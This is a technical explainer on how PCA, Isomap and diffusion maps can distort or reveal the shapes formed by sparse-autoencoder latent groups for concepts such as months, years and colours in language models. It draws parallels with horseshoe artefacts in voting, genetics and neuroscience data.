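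Dalili and Mahdavi also took groups of more than three similar decoder directions and counted how many components PCA needs to explain 80% of the variance among the directions. The median group had 1.67 latents per component in Mistral and 2.18 in GPT-2, so a group of ten latents would need about six components in Mistral and about five in GPT-2. Decoder directions may exaggerate the number of components needed, because a latent that almost never fires counts as much as one that fires constantly. Reconstructions don't have this fault, but PCA still needed ten components to explain 90% of the variance in Dalili and Mahdavi's sample of 726 reconstructions of time-related words in GPT-2. If the sample mixes several concepts, such as days, months and seasons, each of them may need fewer.

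PCA can also show clusters where there is no reason to expect a curve. Like Fel and colleagues, Dalili and Mahdavi trained an SAE whose decoder directions are grouped into blocks. In one block, which responds to sport, a three-dimensional PCA plot separated the names of sports, championships and awards into three clusters.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg asked whether the shape is present in the latents' activations, without the decoder. They used an SAE with 131,072 latents, trained on Google's embedding model gemini-embedding-2, and chose 12 latents related to months. They fed the model all 366 dates from "January 1" to "December 31" and ran PCA on the 12 activations alone. They did the same with 8 colour latents and 374 strongly coloured hex codes. Both plots showed curved structure, and they compared these plots with PCA plots of the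 full vectors.

The decoder directions can't produce this structure, because the calculation doesn't use them. If only one month latent fired on each date, the order of the months would be lost, so any calendar order must come from how the activations vary, for example from latents for neighbouring months firing on the same dates. Peng and colleagues chose the latents and filtered the colours by looking at the data, so the plots show that activations can produce such structure, but not how often they do.

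### What a flat PCA plot can hide

A two-dimensional plot can place distant points on top of each other. For example, a helix looks like a circle from one end. Suppose a helix has radius r, length H and many evenly spaced turns. Its variance is H²/12 along its length and about r²/2 in each of the two directions across it. If H is less than about 2.4r, components 1 and 2 both run across the helix, and the plot is a circle. If years lay on a helix this short, with one turn per decade, years ten apart would coincide in the plot even if the group were complete. Component 3 would separate them.

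Surfaces can fold in a similar way. If the colour bowl is deep enough, its depth becomes component 1, and the plot shows the bowl from the side. The front and back walls then overlap, so two very different hues of similar lightness can appear at the same point. A reader might conclude that the model doesn't distinguish them.

A plot of components 1 and 2 also leaves out structure with less variance, even if it is meaningful. Engels and colleagues met this problem outside latent groups, when they looked for how Mistral represents the answer to problems such as "Two days from Monday is". At the last token before the answer, the main components showed no clear pattern for it. The researchers used linear regression to subtract everything that the starting day or the number of days could explain separately, then ran PCA on what was left. The answers then formed a clear circle, which the larger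 variation from the two inputs had hidden.

The share of variance explained doesn't show whether the rest matters. If components 1 and 2 explain 90% of the variance, the other 10% may be noise, or it may be what separates one decade from the next. Modell and colleagues found clear structure in many of the later components of their text embeddings, so they doubt the usual assumption that these components are mostly noise. Plotting more components makes it less likely that such structure is missed, but it also creates more chances for an accidental pattern. Four components can be paired in six ways, so plotting every pair for 500 groups would produce 3,000 two-dimensional plots.

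## When does PCA bend a line into an arch or a loop?

PCA produces the same few curves whenever points have an order and the similarity of two points depends only on how far apart they are in that order. The components are then waves along the ordering, each oscillating faster than the last. This probably explains why the month loops in Mistral rise and fall along component 3. It also means a concept with a beginning and an end, such as the years of a century, can look like a ring.

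### Why the components are waves

PCA can start from the dot products between points instead of the covariance matrix. Let K be the matrix with entries Kᵢⱼ = pᵢ·pⱼ, where pᵢ is point i after centring. If u is a unit eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ, then √λ uᵢ is the coordinate of point i on one of the principal components.

Suppose n points sit at equal steps around a cycle, as the twelve months do, and their similarity depends only on the number of steps between them. Then Kᵢⱼ = c(i − j), where c repeats every n steps and c(m) = c(−m). Each row of K is the row above it shifted by one place, which makes K a circulant matrix. Now multiply K by the wave uⱼ = cos(2πkj/n), which rises and falls k times around the cycle. Writing m for i − j, entry i of the product is

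Σ c(m) cos(2πk(i − m)/n) = cos(2πki/n) Σ c(m) cos(2πkm/n) + sin(2πki/n) Σ c(m) sin(2πkm/n)

The last sum is zero, because the terms for m and −m cancel. What remains is the original wave multiplied by a number:

λₖ = Σ c(m) cos(2πkm/n)

The wave is therefore an eigenvector for any function c. The sine wave of the same frequency has the same eigenvalue, so the components come in pairs, and plotting the points on any one pair gives a circle. The numbers λₖ are the Fourier transform of c. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives the same link for physical systems on grids of any dimension.

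When similarity falls off gradually with distance, the slowest waves usually have the largest eigenvalues. Components 1 and 2 then complete one cycle around the loop and together trace a ring. Component 3 completes two cycles, and since cos 2θ = cos²θ − sin²θ, it is proportional to x² − y², where x and y are the first two components. This is the equation of a saddle, so in three dimensions the loop looks like the rim of a Pringle crisp. The angle θ still determines every coordinate, so the third component adds no degree of freedom.

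### How many components one loop can fill

The sizes of the waves depend on how similarity falls with distance. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked them out for exponential decay, which fits the way months and years occur together in text. They place the ordering on the interval from −1 to 1 and let similarity fall by a factor of e over a distance σ. On a cycle, they add up the exponentials for every route around it. With many points, the wave that goes around n times has the amplitude

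aₙ = √(2σ/(1 + σ²π²n²))

The variance on each of its two components is proportional to aₙ². If σ is 1, which is half the length of the loop, the variances are proportional to 1/(1 + π²n²) and divide up as follows:

| Times around the loop | Components | Share of variance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | 15.8% | 74.6% |
| 3 | 5 and 6 | 7.1% | 81.7% |
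| 4 | 7 and 8 | 4.0% | 85.7% |
| 5 | 9 and 10 | 2.6% | 88.3% |
| 6 | 11 and 12 | 1.8% | 90.1% |

PCA thus needs 12 components to capture 90% of the variance of a loop with one intrinsic dimension, and a two-dimensional plot of the loop omits 41%. For the twelve months alone, there are only 11 components, and the first seven capture 90%. The ten components that Dalili and Mahdavi needed for time-related words in GPT-2 could therefore come from very few concepts, or even one. The same similarity law also raises some estimates of intrinsic dimension above 1.

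A small share for the first ring isn't evidence against a loop. If similarity decays ten times faster (σ = 0.1), the share drops to 20%. With many points, the share can't exceed about 61%, however slowly similarity decays.

### Arches from an ordering with two ends

If the ordering has two ends, the first and last points are not neighbours, so K is not circulant. The components are still waves, but they don't come in equal pairs. Component 1 is roughly half a wave from one end of the ordering to the other, and component 2 is roughly a full wave that separates the middle from both ends.

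The simplest case is a random walk, which has no cycle or destination because every step goes in a new random direction. In many dimensions, the squared distance between two points of the walk grows in proportion to the number of steps between them, so similarity again depends only on separation. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, showed that component k of a long walk follows cos(πkt), where t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Its share of the variance is 6/(π²k²), which gives 61% for component 1 and 15% for component 2, so anyone judging the walk by its variance would conclude that it was nearly flat and had a clear shape. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the cosine curves.

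Since cos 2πt = 2cos²πt − 1, a plot of component 1 against component 2 is a parabola, or arch. Later pairs of components trace more elaborate Lissajous curves, which are made by plotting two waves of different frequencies against each other. Component 2 against component 3 gives a loop with two short tails, like a simple drawing of a fish. The loop contains the middle two thirds of the ordering. If the years from 1900 to 1999 followed this pattern, 1917 and 1983 would fall at the same point, and the years between them would appear to form a ring.

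Even components 1 and 2 can come close to a ring. For an open ordering with exponential similarity, Karkada and colleagues found that component 1 follows sin(k₁x), with

k₁ = π − arctan(σk₁)

This wave turns back before it reaches the ends of the ordering, so the tips of the arch curl inwards. The gap between the tips, as a fraction of the plot's width, is sin k₁. The gap is 96% for σ = 2 and 90% for σ = 1, so both plots are clearly arches. For σ = 0.1, when similarity fades over a twentieth of the ordering, the gap is only 28%, and a plain line looks like a ring with a piece missing. The ring of years that Engels and colleagues saw in GPT-2 may have been an arch of this kind. Modell and colleagues later found an open curve in the same group.

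### Votes, genes and brain signals

People misread these curves, or risked misreading them, long before anyone applied PCA to language models. Archaeologists saw the arch when they tried to put finds in chronological order, ecologists saw it in surveys of species along a slope or shore, and psychologists named it the Guttman effect.

Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, calculated how often each pair of 401 members of the US House of Representatives disagreed in 669 votes held in 2005. They treated these rates as distances, compressed the large distances because they considered only small ones reliable, and applied multidimensional scaling, a relative of PCA that starts from distances. The members' positions formed two horseshoes, one for each party. PCA on the raw votes gave a similar picture.

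To explain the horseshoes, Diaconis and colleagues assumed that the members of a party stand at equal intervals along a line from left to right. Their formulas for one such line put about 52% of the variance on component 1 and 18% on component 2, which produces a horseshoe whose tips curl slightly inwards. The real votes showed the same pattern, with the most extreme members placed slightly in from the tips. Component 2 separates moderates from both extremes, so an analyst could easily mistake it for a second political dimension, although the model has only one.

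Geneticists map principal components across a continent, and waves on these maps can look like traces of particular migrations. In *Interpreting principal components analyses of spatial population genetic variation*, Novembre and Stephens simulated populations on a grid that exchanged migrants with their neighbours at a constant rate, with no special migrations. The maps still showed a gradient, a second gradient at right angles to it, a saddle and a mound. These patterns appeared in run after run, with only occasional changes in their order. In another simulation the populations lived along a line, and a standard test found 12 statistically significant components. These components were not noise, but they all came from a single spatial variable. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012) responded in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* with versions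 of PCA that correct for similarity between neighbours.

In neuroscience, this problem is called "phantom oscillations", after the title of a 2023 paper by Shinn. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, explain that PCA extracts oscillating components from signals that are smooth or are shifted copies of one another, even if nothing in the brain oscillates. They add that very different datasets can yield similar components, so one can infer little from the components about what produced the data.

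### Where language models get the pattern

Karkada and colleagues trace the waves in language models to the text the models learn from. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j appear near each other. The central assumption is a symmetry:

Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ × (a function of the distance between i and j)

For the months, this means that March and May keep company as often as October and December do, once the frequency of each word is taken into account. Word embeddings, which are simpler than language models and give each word a single fixed vector, learn from such pair frequencies alone. Their dot products come to approximate

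Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

which measures how far a pair's frequency exceeds chance. If the symmetry holds, M depends only on distance, the dot products do too, and the waves follow.

The pair frequencies in 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia fit this assumption well. Embeddings built from them put the months in a ring and the years from 1700 to 2020 on an open, bent curve. Pairs of components for the years traced the predicted Lissajous curves, with kinks at the two world wars because the large number of articles about those years broke the symmetry. When the researchers treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the dates produced the Lissajous curves of a closed loop.

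In the language model Gemma 2 2B, the activation vectors for months and years were arranged in much the same way, although the proof covers only word embeddings. The similarity between two vectors didn't depend only on how far apart they were in time. Gemma processes years digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 had similar vectors.

The formula gets the relative sizes of the waves about right but usually gets their absolute sizes wrong, partly because the real M has many negative eigenvalues, which the simple version of the theory rules out. The exponential curve also doesn't fit the similarity of a month with itself, which affects the percentages above. Changing all the self-similarities by the same amount shifts every eigenvalue by that amount, which keeps the waves in order but changes their shares. The 59% figure therefore illustrates the law but doesn't predict the share in any particular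 model.

The ring of months doesn't depend on sentences that mention two months together. Karkada and colleagues replaced the co-occurrence frequency of every pair of months with the value expected by chance, so that the months' own block of M contained only zeros. When they ran PCA on 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, leaving out "May" because of its other meaning, the months still formed a ring in the right order. That order can be recovered from how often each month appears near other words. "Ski", for example, appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Ten such seasonal words were enough to restore the ring, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. That a ring can form without sentences that list the months helps explain why the pattern is so common.

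Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From data statistics to feature geometry*, found the ring without using a network, by running PCA directly on records of which of the twelve month names appeared in each chunk of Wikipedia text. Whether a network keeps a ring that is in its data depends partly on how tightly it has to compress its features. They tested this by training small autoencoders with a ReLU on twelve artificial features that were correlated in a cycle. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the autoencoders arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, they arranged them in opposite pairs, and with twelve, they gave each feature its own direction, perpendicular to the others.

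### Chords and stars

Months have the symmetry of a cycle, but other concepts have other symmetries. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-invariant statistics determine embedding geometry*, extended the theory to any finite group of symmetries and to continuous ones such as rotations of a sphere. The symmetry determines which functions replace the sines and cosines, and their sizes depend on the text. For the months, the first four components matched the predicted waves with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 after shuffling the labels.

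The second example is the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Moving two chords up by the same interval, or turning both upside down, hardly changes how often they occur together, and this symmetry accounts for 82% of the variation in M. Under the theory, the major and minor chords must then form two interleaved circles. The chords followed the order of the circle of fifths, a standard diagram of harmony, and their predicted positions matched the real ones with a cosine similarity of 0.98.

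The third example shows that the number of components can be a misleading guide to the dimension of a surface. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had reported that language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. If the similarity of two stars depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the components are spherical harmonics, which are the equivalent of waves on a sphere. The first three blocks of these harmonics have three, five and seven components, and the first block alone gives an ordinary sphere. Storan and colleagues found these three blocks, in this order, in five of the seven models. In theory the blocks take up 15 components in total, although two coordinates are enough to locate a star.

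The evidence that the sphere comes from text is weaker. It rests on four astronomy books, which Storan and colleagues chose from 24 because the word frequencies in those four already tracked angles in the sky. A much larger sample of Wikipedia showed no such relation. The team also stresses that many families of words lack this kind of symmetry, and that applying the theorems to activations inside a language model relies on an empirical assumption.

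### How to tell a cycle from a line

In activation vectors, the faster waves are part of the representation, although the word "phantom" suggests they are artefacts. PCA only rotates the cloud of points, so a ripple along component 3 exists in the positions of the points themselves. The waves also carry usable information. When Karkada and colleagues trained linear probes to read the year from word embeddings, each faster wave they included let the probes locate the year more precisely.

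An arch or loop in a PCA plot is easy to misinterpret. Suppose a group of latents for temperature forms an arch, with lukewarm at the top and the two extremes at the bottom. This does not justify labelling component 2 "extremeness" and counting two variables, because any ordered concept whose similarity fades with distance gives the same picture. The arch is therefore no evidence that the model represents extremeness separately. A loop is no evidence of a cycle either, since an open line can produce one.

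The distance between the two ends of an ordering distinguishes a true cycle from a bent line. In a cycle, the ends are as close as adjacent points usually are, so December should be about as near to January as June is to July. In a line, the ends are among the most distant pairs, as 1900 and 1999 should be. The labels identify the ends, but the distance must be measured in the full cloud because the curl in a PCA plot can bring distant points together.

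The greenish warbler, which Novembre and Stephens analysed, shows why the test must use the right kind of distance. Its populations form a closed ring around the Tibetan plateau. The two ends of the chain overlap in Siberia, but birds from opposite ends don't mate with each other. PCA on the birds' genes gave a horseshoe because the populations that meet in Siberia are not genetic neighbours.

The eigenvalues are a second, weaker clue. A cycle has eigenvalues in equal pairs, while the horseshoe for a single party has eigenvalues of 52% and 18%. But noise and uneven spacing can split the pairs of a true cycle, and a line can also have nearly equal eigenvalues. For an open ordering with σ = 0.1, the variances of components 1 and 2 differ by only 8%.

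With SAE latents, the test can also miss a real loop. If a group of month latents lacks the ones for November and December, those months may have no points in the cloud. The cloud then runs from January to October and looks like a line, even though the model's representation may be a complete ring. Finding no loop is therefore convincing only if the group covers the whole ordering, or if the ends are also far apart in the full activation vectors.

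## What do Isomap and diffusion maps recover that PCA misses?

PCA works with straight-line distances, which can mislead when the data lie on a bent curve. If the curve is an arch, for example, the two ends of an ordering may lie close together. Isomap and diffusion maps rely only on the distances between near neighbours and work out the rest by moving from neighbour to neighbour, so they can straighten bends that PCA leaves in place. However, the researcher has to decide what counts as near, and a bad choice can produce a wrong shape.

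### The neighbour graph

Both methods start from a neighbour graph, as does UMAP. The graph links each point either to its k nearest points or to every point within a fixed radius, and each link's length is the straight-line distance between its two points. Straight-line distance is a good approximation to distance along a curve over short stretches. Two points 30 degrees apart on a circle are 1% closer in a straight line than along the arc, while two opposite points are 36% closer.

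Linking each point to all others within a fixed radius can leave points in sparse regions without links. Linking each point to its k nearest neighbours adapts to the density, but gives every point k links even if the k-th neighbour is far away. Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford (2000), in *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, find k easier to set, but warn that it may mislead when the local dimension varies across the data. The local dimension can vary in group reconstructions, since the points lie on a ray where one latent fires alone and fill part of a plane where two fire together.

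An SAE can also split the graph into disconnected pieces. If each of the six short segments that an SAE made from the circle holds 100 points, every point has 99 others within 0.134 of it, and the nearest point on any other segment is at least 0.866 away. The graph therefore stays in six pieces until k reaches 100. Scaling the reconstructions to the same length doesn't help, because each point's 99 nearest neighbours are then copies of it.

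### How Isomap straightens a curve

Isomap, which Tenenbaum and colleagues introduced, has three steps:

1. Build the neighbour graph.
2. Find the length of the shortest path through the graph between every pair of points. This is the estimate of their geodesic distance.
3. Find coordinates whose straight-line distances match these lengths as well as possible.

The third step is called classical multidimensional scaling. Let dᵢⱼ be the shortest-path length between points i and j, rᵢ the mean of dᵢⱼ² over all j, and m the mean over all pairs. Double centring turns the distances into dot products:

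Bᵢⱼ = −½(dᵢⱼ² − rᵢ − rⱼ + m)

If u is a unit eigenvector of B with eigenvalue λ, then √λ uᵢ is a coordinate of point i, as in PCA. Isomap differs from PCA only in the distances it uses. If dᵢⱼ were the straight-line distance, B would equal the matrix K of dot products between centred points, and Isomap would give the same plot as PCA.

The difference matters most for an open curve. Let sᵢ be the position of point i along the curve, so that dᵢⱼ = |sᵢ − sⱼ|. Double centring then gives

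Bᵢⱼ = (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where s̄ is the mean position. This matrix has only one nonzero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector lists the positions. Isomap therefore draws the curve as a straight line, however much it bends, and all the harmonics that PCA spreads over later components disappear. If the years of a century form an arch in a PCA plot, a correct Isomap plot shows a timeline.

Isomap can also flatten surfaces and higher-dimensional shapes. Tenenbaum and colleagues ran it on 698 artificial images of a face, each with 4,096 pixels, in which only the horizontal pose, the vertical pose and the lighting varied. With six neighbours per point, the three Isomap coordinates correlated with these variables at 0.99, 0.90 and 0.92. PCA did not reveal that only three variables were changing.

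If the manifold is a bent or rolled-up version of a flat convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), Isomap is guaranteed to recover the region as the number of points grows. The neighbourhood radius must be smaller than the gap between separate folds of the manifold and small compared with the radius of its sharpest bend. By the formula in the proof, ensuring that no distance is underestimated by more than 5% requires a neighbourhood radius of at most 0.70 times the smallest radius of curvature. Tenenbaum and colleagues acknowledge that sharp bends, narrow gaps or uneven density can make the required number of points impractically large.

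### Why no flat map fits a closed loop

*Rehabilitating Isomap* (Trosset and Büyükbaş, 2020) describes the method as making two approximations. Shortest paths in the graph approximate geodesic distances, and straight-line distances in the plot approximate the lengths of those paths. The second approximation fails for closed loops, even when the shortest paths match the geodesic distances exactly.

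No flat space of any dimension can exactly reproduce distances measured along a loop. For example, if the twelve months are evenly spaced around a loop of length 12, January and July are 6 apart, and April and October are each 3 from both. In a flat space, a point that is 3 from each of two points 6 apart must be their midpoint, so April and October would have to be in the same place. But they are 6 apart on the loop.

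The eigenvalues show how large the misfit is. On a circle of radius 1, the squared arc length between two points separated by an angle θ between −π and π is θ², which has the Fourier series

θ² = π²/3 − 4(cos θ − ¼ cos 2θ + ⅑ cos 3θ − …)

Double centring removes the constant and multiplies the rest by −½. Since B depends only on the separation, its eigenvectors are again waves around the loop. Their eigenvalues are in the proportion 1, −1/4, 1/9, −1/16 and so on, each appearing twice. An eigenvalue is the variance along a coordinate, which can't be negative, so Isomap leaves out the negative eigenvalues. They are the part of the distances that no set of coordinates can match.

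A two-dimensional Isomap plot of a unit circle is a circle of radius √2, about 1.41. Compared with distances along the original circle, close neighbours are 41% too far apart and opposite points are 10% too close. Tenenbaum and colleagues measure misfit by the residual variance, 1 − R², where R is the correlation between the graph distances and the distances in the plot. A perfect circle has a residual variance of about 4% in two dimensions, so a small misfit is not evidence against a ring.

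The third coordinate is more misleading. It comes from the next largest eigenvalue, 1/9, whose wave rises and falls three times around the loop. A perfectly flat ring therefore looks rippled in a three-dimensional Isomap plot, whereas PCA would show it as flat.

Holes cause a similar problem in surfaces. Two points on opposite edges of a round hole are one diameter apart in a straight line, but the shortest path around the hole is 57% longer. Isomap is designed to preserve the longer distance, so it exaggerates the hole. If a group of colour latents is missing the latent for some range of colours, the cloud may have a hole that the model's representation doesn't have, and Isomap would exaggerate it.

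### What one false link can do

Errors in the graph are more dangerous, because one wrong link can change many shortest-path distances. Suppose the years from 1900 to 1999 lie one unit apart along a curve that bends back on itself, and a single false link of length 1 joins 1910 to 1990. The path from 1900 to 1999 shrinks from 99 units to 20, and about a third of the distances between pairs of years (1,670 of 4,950) become shorter. Isomap would then produce a ring with two short tails. A PCA plot would probably have shown the risk, because a link like this can form only where the curve comes close to itself, as an arch does when its tips curl inwards.

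Balasubramanian and Schwartz (2002), in *The Isomap Algorithm and Topological Stability*, demonstrated such short-circuits on the Swiss roll that Tenenbaum and colleagues had used to illustrate Isomap. They kept the original neighbourhood radius of 5 and added slight noise to the 1,000 points. Isomap's plot then folded over itself and no longer resembled a flat sheet. They argued that a much smaller radius would break the graph into pieces, and that choosing the right radius requires knowing the shape in advance.

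In a published reply, Tenenbaum and colleagues showed that a slightly smaller radius solved the problem. With the noise, any radius from 3.5 to 4.6 gave a correct sheet and a residual variance of at most 1%, compared with 25% at a radius of 5. They recommend trying a range of neighborhood sizes and recording the residual variance and the share of points outside the largest connected piece of the graph for each. A shape that persists over a range where both are low is more credible than one that appears at a single setting. This approach worked on the 1,000-point roll when the standard deviation of the noise was below about 12% of the gap between layers. With 2,000 points, the limit was about 20%.

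The range test has limits for latent groups. Isomap usually discards points outside the largest connected piece of the graph, since their distance from the rest is infinite. In the original paper, the discarded points are a few outliers. If the weekdays form seven separate clusters, the largest piece might be a single day, and discarding the rest would remove most of the concept. The residual variance can also be low for a wrong graph, as with the false ring of years, which fits in two dimensions nearly as well as a true ring.

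### Distances along the curve of years

Modell and colleagues applied the first two steps of Isomap to the group of year latents from GPT-2 small. They built a graph with 10 neighbours per point from the same scaled reconstructions they had plotted with PCA, then measured the distance through the graph from the mean position of 1900 to each point.

The distances from 1900 put the years in almost perfect order, with a Spearman rank correlation with the calendar above 0.99. The Kendall correlation, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, was 0.97, so about 98 or 99 of every 100 pairs were in the right order. This is good evidence that the order runs along an open curve. On a closed ring, the distance from 1900 would have risen until the middle of the century and then fallen, giving a correlation near zero.

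Recent years take up more of the curve than earlier ones. Modell and colleagues found this by comparing the graph distance between each pair of points with the number of years separating them. The graph distances are almost proportional to differences in log(2019 − year), with a Pearson correlation of 0.99. They chose 2019 because GPT-2 came out that year. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901, and half of the curve's length comes after 1970.

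The evidence for the stretching is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Modell and colleagues chose the logarithmic scale after seeing that calendar years fit poorly, and they tested it on the same group. Any smooth open curve fits some scale perfectly, since distance along the curve is one such scale. A good fit is therefore informative only because the logarithmic scale is simple and because it would make sense for a model to distinguish recent years more finely.

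Distances along the manifold were also useful for the dates of the year in OpenAI's text embeddings. The cosine similarity of two dates tracked their calendar separation only when the dates were close together, while the distance through the graph was nearly proportional to it at all ranges, with a correlation of 0.97. However, Modell and colleagues saw this regularity only after reducing the embeddings to their first few principal components, a step they skipped for the years.

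### Does the smallest connected graph have the right shape?

Modell and colleagues set k to the smallest value that makes the graph connected. This keeps links short, which reduces the risk of short-circuits. It also requires no judgement at this stage about the expected shape.

But whether the graph is connected depends on the sparsest part of the point cloud. If one year is rare in the text, k may have to be raised until that year's few points link to the rest. The larger k also adds links at every other point, and some of these may join parts of the curve that should be separate. A single outlying cluster can have the same effect.

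The rule can also make a closed loop look open. Points scattered around a ring have gaps of different sizes, and the smallest radius that connects them bridges every gap except the widest. The resulting graph is an open chain, with the distances of a line. The smallest k can leave the same gap. A loop of years whose widest gap falls between 1999 and 1900 could therefore look like an open curve. Repeating the measurement with larger values of k would show whether that gap soon closes, although a link across it could also be a short-circuit. The distance between the ends in the full cloud helps to distinguish a real loop from a short-circuit.

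Modell and colleagues warn that short-circuits can cause enormous errors and that researchers often have to remove links by hand. This pruning can bias the result, because someone who expects a timeline will tend to remove the links that spoil it. The order of the years along the pruned graph then depends partly on the researcher's choices.

### What links cosine similarity to distance along the manifold

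Modell and colleagues also proved a theorem about when distances along a manifold correspond to distances in the concept. Let u and v be the unit vectors for two values of a concept, such as two years, and let d be the distance between the values. The theorem assumes that, for values close together, the cosine similarity depends only on d:

cos(u, v) = g(d²)

Here g is a smooth function that decreases at zero, and it must be the same everywhere on the manifold. For unit vectors, the squared distance ‖u − v‖² equals 2 − 2cos(u, v). When d is small, g(d²) is approximately 1 + g′(0)d², so

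‖u − v‖ ≈ √(−2g′(0)) d

A path along the manifold consists of many such small steps. Adding them up gives the theorem:

length of the path on the manifold = √(−2g′(0)) × length of the matching path through the concept's values

For example, if cosine similarity falls off as exp(−d²/2σ²), the factor is 1/σ. With σ equal to 10 years, a path across 50 years has a length of 5. Only the small steps enter the sum, so the similarity between vectors for distant years doesn't affect the length. Graph distances can therefore match the calendar even when cosine similarities between distant dates don't.

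The smoothness condition excludes the exponential law that Karkada and colleagues fitted to the co-occurrence of months and years in text. If cosine similarity fell off as exp(−d/σ), it would have a sharp peak at d = 0, and ‖u − v‖ would grow with the square root of d. Halving the step size would then multiply the path length by √2, so the length would grow without limit as the steps shrank. In practice, the steps can't be shorter than one year, so the graph distance can still be roughly proportional to the number of years. A good linear fit therefore doesn't prove that the theorem's assumption holds.

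The stretching of recent years on the calendar scale also violates the requirement that g be the same everywhere. *Global Versus Local Methods in Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (de Silva and Tenenbaum) presents a variant of Isomap that can undo conformal distortion, in which the scale varies from place to place but is the same in every direction at each place. Removing the uneven scale from a curve would make the timeline more regular, but it would also remove the finding that recent years take up more of it.

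### Diffusion maps

Coifman and Lafon (2006), in *Diffusion maps*, replaced the shortest path with a random walk. Instead of making each link either present or absent, they give every pair of points a weight that fades with distance:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/ε)

The number ε sets the scale, and points much further apart than √ε have almost no connection. Next comes a correction for density. The sum q(x) = Σ k(x, y) over all points y is large where points are crowded, so dividing by it at both ends reduces the weights there:

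k̃(x, y) = k(x, y) / (q(x)q(y))

Dividing each row of this matrix by its total turns the weights into probabilities p(x, y) of stepping from x to y. The matrix P of these probabilities has eigenvectors ψ with Pψ = λψ. The largest eigenvalue is 1, and it belongs to a constant vector that says nothing about the shape. The others supply the coordinates of x:

(λ₁ᵗψ₁(x), λ₂ᵗψ₂(x), …)

The exponent t is the number of steps in the walk. The straight-line distance between two points in these coordinates is called the diffusion distance. It is small if walks that start at the two points are likely to be in the same places after t steps.

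Raising t changes the map because small eigenvalues shrink fastest. Coifman and Lafon illustrate this with 900 points in three clusters. At t = 8, walks have stayed within their own clusters. By t = 64, the two closest clusters have merged, and by t = 1,024, all three have. The number of clusters in a diffusion map of weekdays could likewise depend on t, so a map at a single value of t can't establish that the model has separate states.

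The random walk makes diffusion maps less sensitive to noise than Isomap. A single false link can create a shortcut in Isomap's shortest paths, whereas the diffusion distance adds up all routes of a given length, so one false link usually contributes little. Coifman and Lafon require √ε to be larger than the noise, but it must also be smaller than the gap between separate parts of the curve, or the walk will jump across. In one test, they added noise to a coil that closes on itself, and the first two diffusion coordinates still formed a perfect circle.

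The density correction was tested on three closed curves with points crowded in some places and sparse in others. With the correction, plotting the first two coordinates turned each curve into a perfect circle, with points placed according to their distance along the original curve. Without it, the plots tended to have corners where points were crowded. The correction helps with latent groups from ordinary text, which covers a concept's values unevenly, but it can't fill a region with no points.

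On a closed loop, the first two diffusion-map coordinates are cos θ and sin θ, so a bent loop, such as the months in Mistral, becomes a flat circle. On an open curve, the first two coordinates are cos(πs) and cos(2πs), where s runs from 0 at one end to 1 at the other. These form an arch, so diffusion maps don't straighten the curve as Isomap does. They do prevent the arch's tips from curling inwards, because cos(πs) keeps decreasing from one end to the other. An open curve therefore looks clearly different from a loop, provided that the walk can't jump between the ends.

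The graded weights can also restore the order of a circle that an SAE has broken into six segments. With ε = 0.25, the weight between the nearest ends of two adjacent segments is about 400 times the weight between the nearest ends of two segments that are two places apart. A walk rarely leaves its segment, but when it does, it almost always moves to an adjacent one. Because the segments are arranged symmetrically, the slowest waves around them place them at the corners of a hexagon. The gaps remain, but the segments are in the correct order, whereas an Isomap graph with a small k would split into six disconnected pieces.

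### How a diffusion map can hide a dimension

The same waves can make a surface look like a curve. Take a flat strip of length 3 and width 1, with x measuring position along it and y position across it. With many evenly spread points and a small ε, the coordinates approach

cos(k₁πx/3) cos(k₂πy)

for whole numbers k₁ and k₂, leaving out the constant case in which both are 0. Dsilva, Talmon and colleagues (2015), in *Parsimonious Representation of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems Through Manifold Learning*, use this formula to explain why some coordinates repeat others. The order of the coordinates depends on k₁²/9 + k₂², with the smallest value first:

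| Coordinate | Formula | k₁²/9 + k₂² | Direction it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cos(πx/3) | 0.11 | length |
| 2 | cos(2πx/3) | 0.44 | length |
| 3 and 4 | cos(πx) and cos(πy) | 1 | length and width |
| 5 | cos(πx/3) cos(πy) | 1.11 | both |

As on an open curve, the second coordinate is always twice the square of the first, minus 1, so a plot of the two is a parabola. Points at the same position along the strip coincide in the plot, wherever they are across it, so the strip looks one-dimensional.

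The width first appears in the third coordinate, and even there it is not cleanly separated, because at a ratio of exactly 3 to 1, cos(πx) and cos(πy) are tied and the third and fourth coordinates can be any mixture of the two. If the strip is slightly shorter, the third coordinate captures the width alone, and if it is slightly longer, the fourth does. Chen and Meilă (2019), in *Selecting the independent coordinates of manifolds with large aspect ratios*, give the general rule that the width first appears at the coordinate whose number is the length divided by the width, rounded up.

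A longer walk makes the width even harder to see. The second eigenvalue equals the first raised to the fourth power, and the two tied eigenvalues each equal the first raised to the ninth. If t is large enough to shrink the first coordinate to 90% of its size, the second coordinate shrinks to 66% and the width coordinate to 39%.

Isomap avoids this problem because a strip is convex and flat. The strip's Isomap coordinates are x and y, even if it is rolled up in the original space. The width appears as the second coordinate and accounts for 10% of the variance.

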